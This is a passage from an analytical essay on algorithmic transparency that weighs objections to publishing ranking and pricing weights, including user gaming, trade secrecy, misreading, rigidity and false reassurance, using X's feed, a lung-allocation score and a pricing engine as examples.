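People could learn more from the measures used to judge product teams than from the weights. The summary of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* explains that companies reward these teams for short-term gains in use. Suppose a team earns a bonus when people spend more time in the app. If public criticism forces the platform to cut the reply weight, the team still has a reason to win back the lost time by raising another weight. A reader who knew about the bonus could predict the direction of many later changes. Knowing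 about the bonus would also be useful at companies like Kuaishou and Shopee, where people would learn little from a list of weights. But a company could describe its measures vaguely, and managers may reward things that aren't written down.

### Gaming

The most common objection is that people will exploit what they learn. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as deliberately changing behaviour to alter a system's estimate without altering the quality it estimates. If an insurer judges health from a fitness tracker, a customer who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the system, but one who takes up running is not. Similarly, a writer games a feed by ending a post with a question they don't care about, but not by writing a better post.

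Bambauer and Zarsky describe four tactics:

| Tactic | Possible example in a feed |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the system | Arranging a spam campaign in private messages |
| Changing conduct | Adding a question to attract replies |
| Falsifying the input | Paying for replies from fake accounts |
| Confusing the system | Flooding it with misleading reactions |

Knowing the weights helps most with changing conduct and falsifying inputs, because the weights show which actions are worth the effort. Suppose an hour's work on a post could raise either the probability of a like by four percentage points or the probability of a copied link by 0.3 percentage points. Under X's August weights, the first change would add 0.02 to the post's score and the second would add 0.06, so a writer who knew the weights would work on getting the link copied.

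Cofone and Strandburg think operators exaggerate the danger. They argue that disclosure can do serious harm only if four conditions hold:

- The system relies on a proxy only loosely related to what the operator wants.
- People can change what the proxy measures.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change doesn't make them more deserving.

The blood-type points in the lung score fail the second condition, since patients can't change their blood type. Replies in a feed can meet all four conditions, because a reply is weak evidence that a post is good and adding a question to a post takes almost no effort.

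Cofone and Strandburg suggest that operators can often reveal which factors count without revealing their weights, which people usually need to game a system. They note that banks do this with credit decisions. By this reasoning, X's January 2026 release, which gave the formula without the numbers, was better than the August one. But marketers wrote guides to the January release too. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the weights were hidden, but still advised brands to excite people enough to reply but never enough to report. Withholding the numbers may have made such advice less effective, but it also withheld how much each factor counts against the others, which affected people would want to dispute.

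Secrecy also gives some people an advantage. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that richer and better-educated people usually have more time and money for gaming the system. A marketing agency can estimate what the feed rewards from its thousands of posts, but someone who posts once a week has too little data to do so. Publishing the weights should narrow that gap, though it won't help people who refuse to game the system because they think it's dishonest.

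Operators can also defend themselves by collecting more data, using factors that people can't easily change, making the formula more complex or changing it often. Complexity and frequent changes would make published weights harder to use, but better proxies would not. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a software company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. If it switched to grades in software engineering and said so, applicants would have a reason to study.

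### When disclosure helps the operator

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, turn this idea into a formal model. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs at a fixed wage of 10. Half of them are talented and produce 16 each, while the others produce nothing. There are two things an applicant can acquire:

- A qualification adds 4 to anyone's output. Getting it takes effort, though less for talented people.
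- A trait, such as an unusual hobby, adds nothing to output. At first, 80% of the talented applicants have it and 20% of the others.

While the hiring rule is secret, applicants don't know which trait the firm looks for. When the firm publishes the rule, everyone easily acquires the trait, so it no longer helps the firm choose between them. The effect on the firm's profit depends on who then gets the qualification. The table applies Wang and colleagues' formulas to these invented numbers.

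| Who gets the qualification under a secret rule | Who gets it under a public rule | Profit, secret rule | Profit, public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 140 | 0 |
| Nobody | Talented applicants | 140 | 500 |
| Nobody | Everyone | 140 | 200 |
| Talented applicants | Talented applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 340 | 200 |

In the first row, the firm with a secret rule hires the 50 people who have the trait. Forty of them are talented, so it gets 640 of output for 500 in wages. After publication, it can't tell which applicants are talented, and the average applicant would produce 8 for a wage of 10, so it hires nobody.

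In the second row, talented applicants can no longer rely on the trait, so they get the qualification. The others decide it is not worth getting. The firm hires 50 people who each produce 20. In the third row, everyone gets the qualification and the firm hires them all. The firm gains from publishing in that case only because the qualification adds more than 3.4 to each person's output.

Disclosure therefore helps the firm when it leads people to make a useful effort they would otherwise have skipped and the benefit of that effort outweighs the lost information. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers publication, the applicants prefer secrecy. In the second row, for example, ten untalented people lose their jobs, and the talented have to pay for a qualification they didn't need before. When the qualification is only moderately expensive and everyone gets it, both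 the firm and the applicants can gain.

In a feed, the trait corresponds to a question added to draw replies, and the qualification to a better post. X would gain from publishing its weights if writers found that adding questions no longer helped and improved their posts instead. But for that to happen, X would have to act like the firm in the model, which stops relying on the trait once everyone has it. If X kept rewarding every predicted reply, writers would have no reason to stop adding questions.

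### Posting after August 2026

Plenty of evidence shows that people tried to use X's weights. In *X Opens Algorithm*, Houghton (2026) told musicians to end promotional posts with a question, such as which mix to release first, and to get their keenest fans to comment within 15 minutes. He also warned of a penalty for outside links and said the first half-hour was decisive, but neither of these is an objective weight.

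This shows that people were given advice, but not that they changed their behaviour. Researchers could check whether people followed the advice by counting the posts that ask readers to reply or copy the link before and after 13 August, and comparing the trend with that on another platform over the same months. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

X's own defences offer some evidence about the effect of publication. According to Mick, X added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Posts that provoked replies were a problem well before August, so the reply label is weak evidence. But the code also refers to a check for "copy link bait". Few writers can have had a reason to ask for copied links before they learned that X gave a copied link 40 times the weight of a like. The check therefore suggests that X had seen or expected such posts.

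### Trade secrecy

A rival that copied X's weights would not get X's feed, because the weights suit X's predictor and users. If people on the rival's platform replied twice as often as people on X, the same reply weight would have twice the effect on the average score. The rival would learn that X gives weight to copied links, which X may have decided to do after expensive tests, but it would have to run its own tests to find a suitable weight.

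Some companies have disclosed this kind of information voluntarily. Pinterest's engineers published the standard weights for saves and related impressions in its main feed, and Zalando's published the form of their pricing formula. Cofone and Strandburg doubt that companies need trade secrecy when they have other advantages over competitors, such as a network that people join because their friends are on it, and add that companies can use secrecy claims to avoid accountability. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, accept that some disclosures could expose trade secrets, but think much of the resistance to disclosure comes from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

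The objection is stronger for pricing. Suppose the earlier seller, which pays €20 for each unit, maximises profit plus 0.5 times revenue. Each euro of sales then counts as €1.50 and each euro of cost as €1, so the seller acts as if a unit cost €13.33 (20 divided by 1.5). A rival that knew the weight and the cost would know how low the seller would go in a price war. Customers could also lose if sellers that can predict each other's reactions stop undercutting one another. Customers most need to know that the formula counts profit and revenue but not what they save, and the seller would give away much less by disclosing only that.

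### Misreading

X tried to correct the belief that one report cancels 468 likes, with mixed success. Three days after X's explanation, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) described replies, quotes and direct-message shares as worth about "5 points per action", although Hutchinson had said earlier in the article that the algorithm works from predictions. Mick, who reads every release, has since correctly told his followers that the weight on "not interested" multiplies X's prediction and does not subtract a fixed amount for each tap.

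Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from one number. Mick reported that X now penalises "not interested" more heavily, which was true compared with the week before. The comparison with August is less simple, because X has also raised the weight on likes since then.

| | August 2026 | Mick's latest review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | 29% larger |
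| Weight on a like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 42% larger |
| Expected likes that offset one expected "not interested" | 86.4 | 78.7 | 9% fewer |
| Expected follows that offset one expected "not interested" | 10.8 | 13.9 | 29% more |

X has therefore increased the weight of "not interested" relative to follows and reduced it relative to likes. Because the like weight is higher, one expected report now offsets about 331 expected likes, so the 468 figure is out of date even when stated correctly.

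X could prevent some of these errors by publishing the exchange rates itself, with the usual frequency of each action. Readers still couldn't tell from these figures what they will see. Stray and colleagues point out that a user may see little of a heavily weighted type of content if other people produce little of it. But secrecy doesn't prevent misreading either. When X left out its weights in January, marketers used numbers from 2023 instead.

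### Rigidity

Publication could make weights harder to correct. People who benefit from a published weight can campaign to keep it, and a company may avoid a sensible change because it expects bad headlines.

The evidence so far is against the claim that publishing weights makes them harder to change. X has changed the weight on "not interested" four times since August. OPTN's board approved a higher weight on distance for lungs in November 2025, and it took effect in May 2026 despite objections from the Lung Transplant Foundation and 17 other groups. Neither case is a perfect test, because X doesn't need anyone's permission to change its feed and OPTN used an emergency procedure.

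Some resistance to change is also desirable. If a landlord wants to halve the weight on comfort in January, it is good for the tenants to hear about it first. The landlord could still make urgent changes immediately, but those changes would have to expire unless someone justified them.

A more likely problem is that operators will correct the system without changing the published weights. OPTN fixed the blood-type points by changing the rating scale, not the weight. X's new labels, if they are in force, cancel a post's reply points without changing the reply weight. Both corrections were reasonable and appear in public documents, but neither appears in the list of weights.

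### False reassurance

A company can also publish its weights to look accountable while revealing little about its system's effects. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that X's releases of "redacted" code offer a "pretense" of transparency and give the impression that someone could use the code to audit the platform.

The worry is that publication will replace the measurement of outcomes. In 2023, the year it first published its weights, Twitter made independent research harder by ending free access to its data interface. The timing doesn't show that one decision led to the other, and researchers continued to study the platform. The experiment on the feed's political effects began a few months after the release, and the study of users' values followed in 2024.

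The Knight-Georgetown Institute would require platforms to measure outcomes as well. Platforms often keep a "holdout" group of users who don't receive new changes. The institute wants them to maintain these groups continuously for at least 12 months at a time, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

Suppose a platform makes 20 changes in a year, each after a two-week test showed that people spent more time in the app. In December, 62% of the holdout group, who still have last year's feed, say the feed is worth their time, compared with 55% of everyone else. The short tests measured only time in the app, so they would not have shown this difference. However, the holdout only allows a comparison with last year's feed, which may also have been bad. Both groups also read posts by writers who have adapted to the new weights, so the comparison does not capture some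 of the harm this adaptation causes.

### Five ways to disclose

Publishing a list of numbers is only one option.

| Form | What affected people learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Full values | Every weight in the formula | What the weights do in practice |
| Exchange rates with ranges | How much of one aim the operator gives up for another, and when this matters | Why the operator chose those rates |
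| Change log | What changed, when and why | The full trade-off, unless they also have the starting values |
| Access for regulators or vetted researchers | The inspectors' conclusions | The numbers behind them |
| Settings that users control | What happens when they choose differently | How the system treats everyone else |

Full values are the easiest for an operator to publish but also the easiest to misread. They go out of date too, as Narayanan warned about Twitter's first list in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Exchange rates with ranges take more work to publish, but people can more easily agree or disagree with them.

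Restricted access is the best answer to objections about gaming and trade secrecy. Stray and colleagues argue that a good audit could provide most of the benefits of open code and user data without making either public. But the public then has to rely on auditors to notice and object to the trade-offs it cares about. The first audits under the Digital Services Act suggest that auditors can't yet do this, since most of them only compared documents.

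Settings let people change a trade-off instead of just reading about it. Narayanan thought explicit controls would be far better for Twitter's users than teaching the algorithm through negative feedback. Settings may also make gaming harder, because a writer who doesn't know how each reader has set the weights can't tailor a post to all of them. But settings work only when most of the downsides fall on the person choosing.

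### Applying them to a building, a feed and a shop

For a building controller, it is probably enough to publish exchange rates with ranges, along with separate settings for rooms with one occupant. Disclosure would add little risk of gaming, because an office worker who wants more heat can already hold an ice pack to the thermostat without knowing any weights. A rival manufacturer would learn little, since a weight that suits one building may fail in another. The published rates could still give false reassurance, because a controller can fail to achieve the trade-off its weights describe. The landlord could address this by displaying each room's recorded temperatures next to the exchange rate. Writing the rate into a lease could be too rigid, since the landlord might need to save energy quickly during a shortage. A guaranteed minimum temperature would protect tenants and leave the landlord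 more room to adjust.

A feed needs several forms of disclosure at once. The platform could publish its weights with the average and range of each prediction, keep a change log, and give auditors access to the predictor. Gaming remains a serious objection, and a detailed log makes it easier by telling marketers about every change. Publishing the log a month late would slow them down, and readers could still judge the platform's priorities. People could also still misread the weights, because even accurate exchange rates don't show them what will appear in their feeds. Trade secrecy is a weak objection as long as the predictor stays private. The platform should also publish outcome measures, since no one could have foreseen the political effects at X from the weights alone.

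For a pricing engine, the public statement could list what the formula includes, what it leaves out and which constraints apply, while regulators see the exact weights. That would answer most of the objection about trade secrets, and a short statement in words is harder to misread than a number. It could still give people false reassurance, because a seller can describe its aims honestly while its predictor finds new ways to charge some customers more. Regulators would therefore need to compare the prices that different people pay.

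The risk of gaming comes mainly from disclosing the predictor's inputs, not the weights. Knowing that a shop counts profit and revenue won't get anyone a discount. But if shoppers learn that the software treats an abandoned basket as a sign of price sensitivity, they can abandon theirs and wait for a better offer. A parent who needs infant formula tonight can't wait, so the people with the most urgent needs would benefit least from knowing this.
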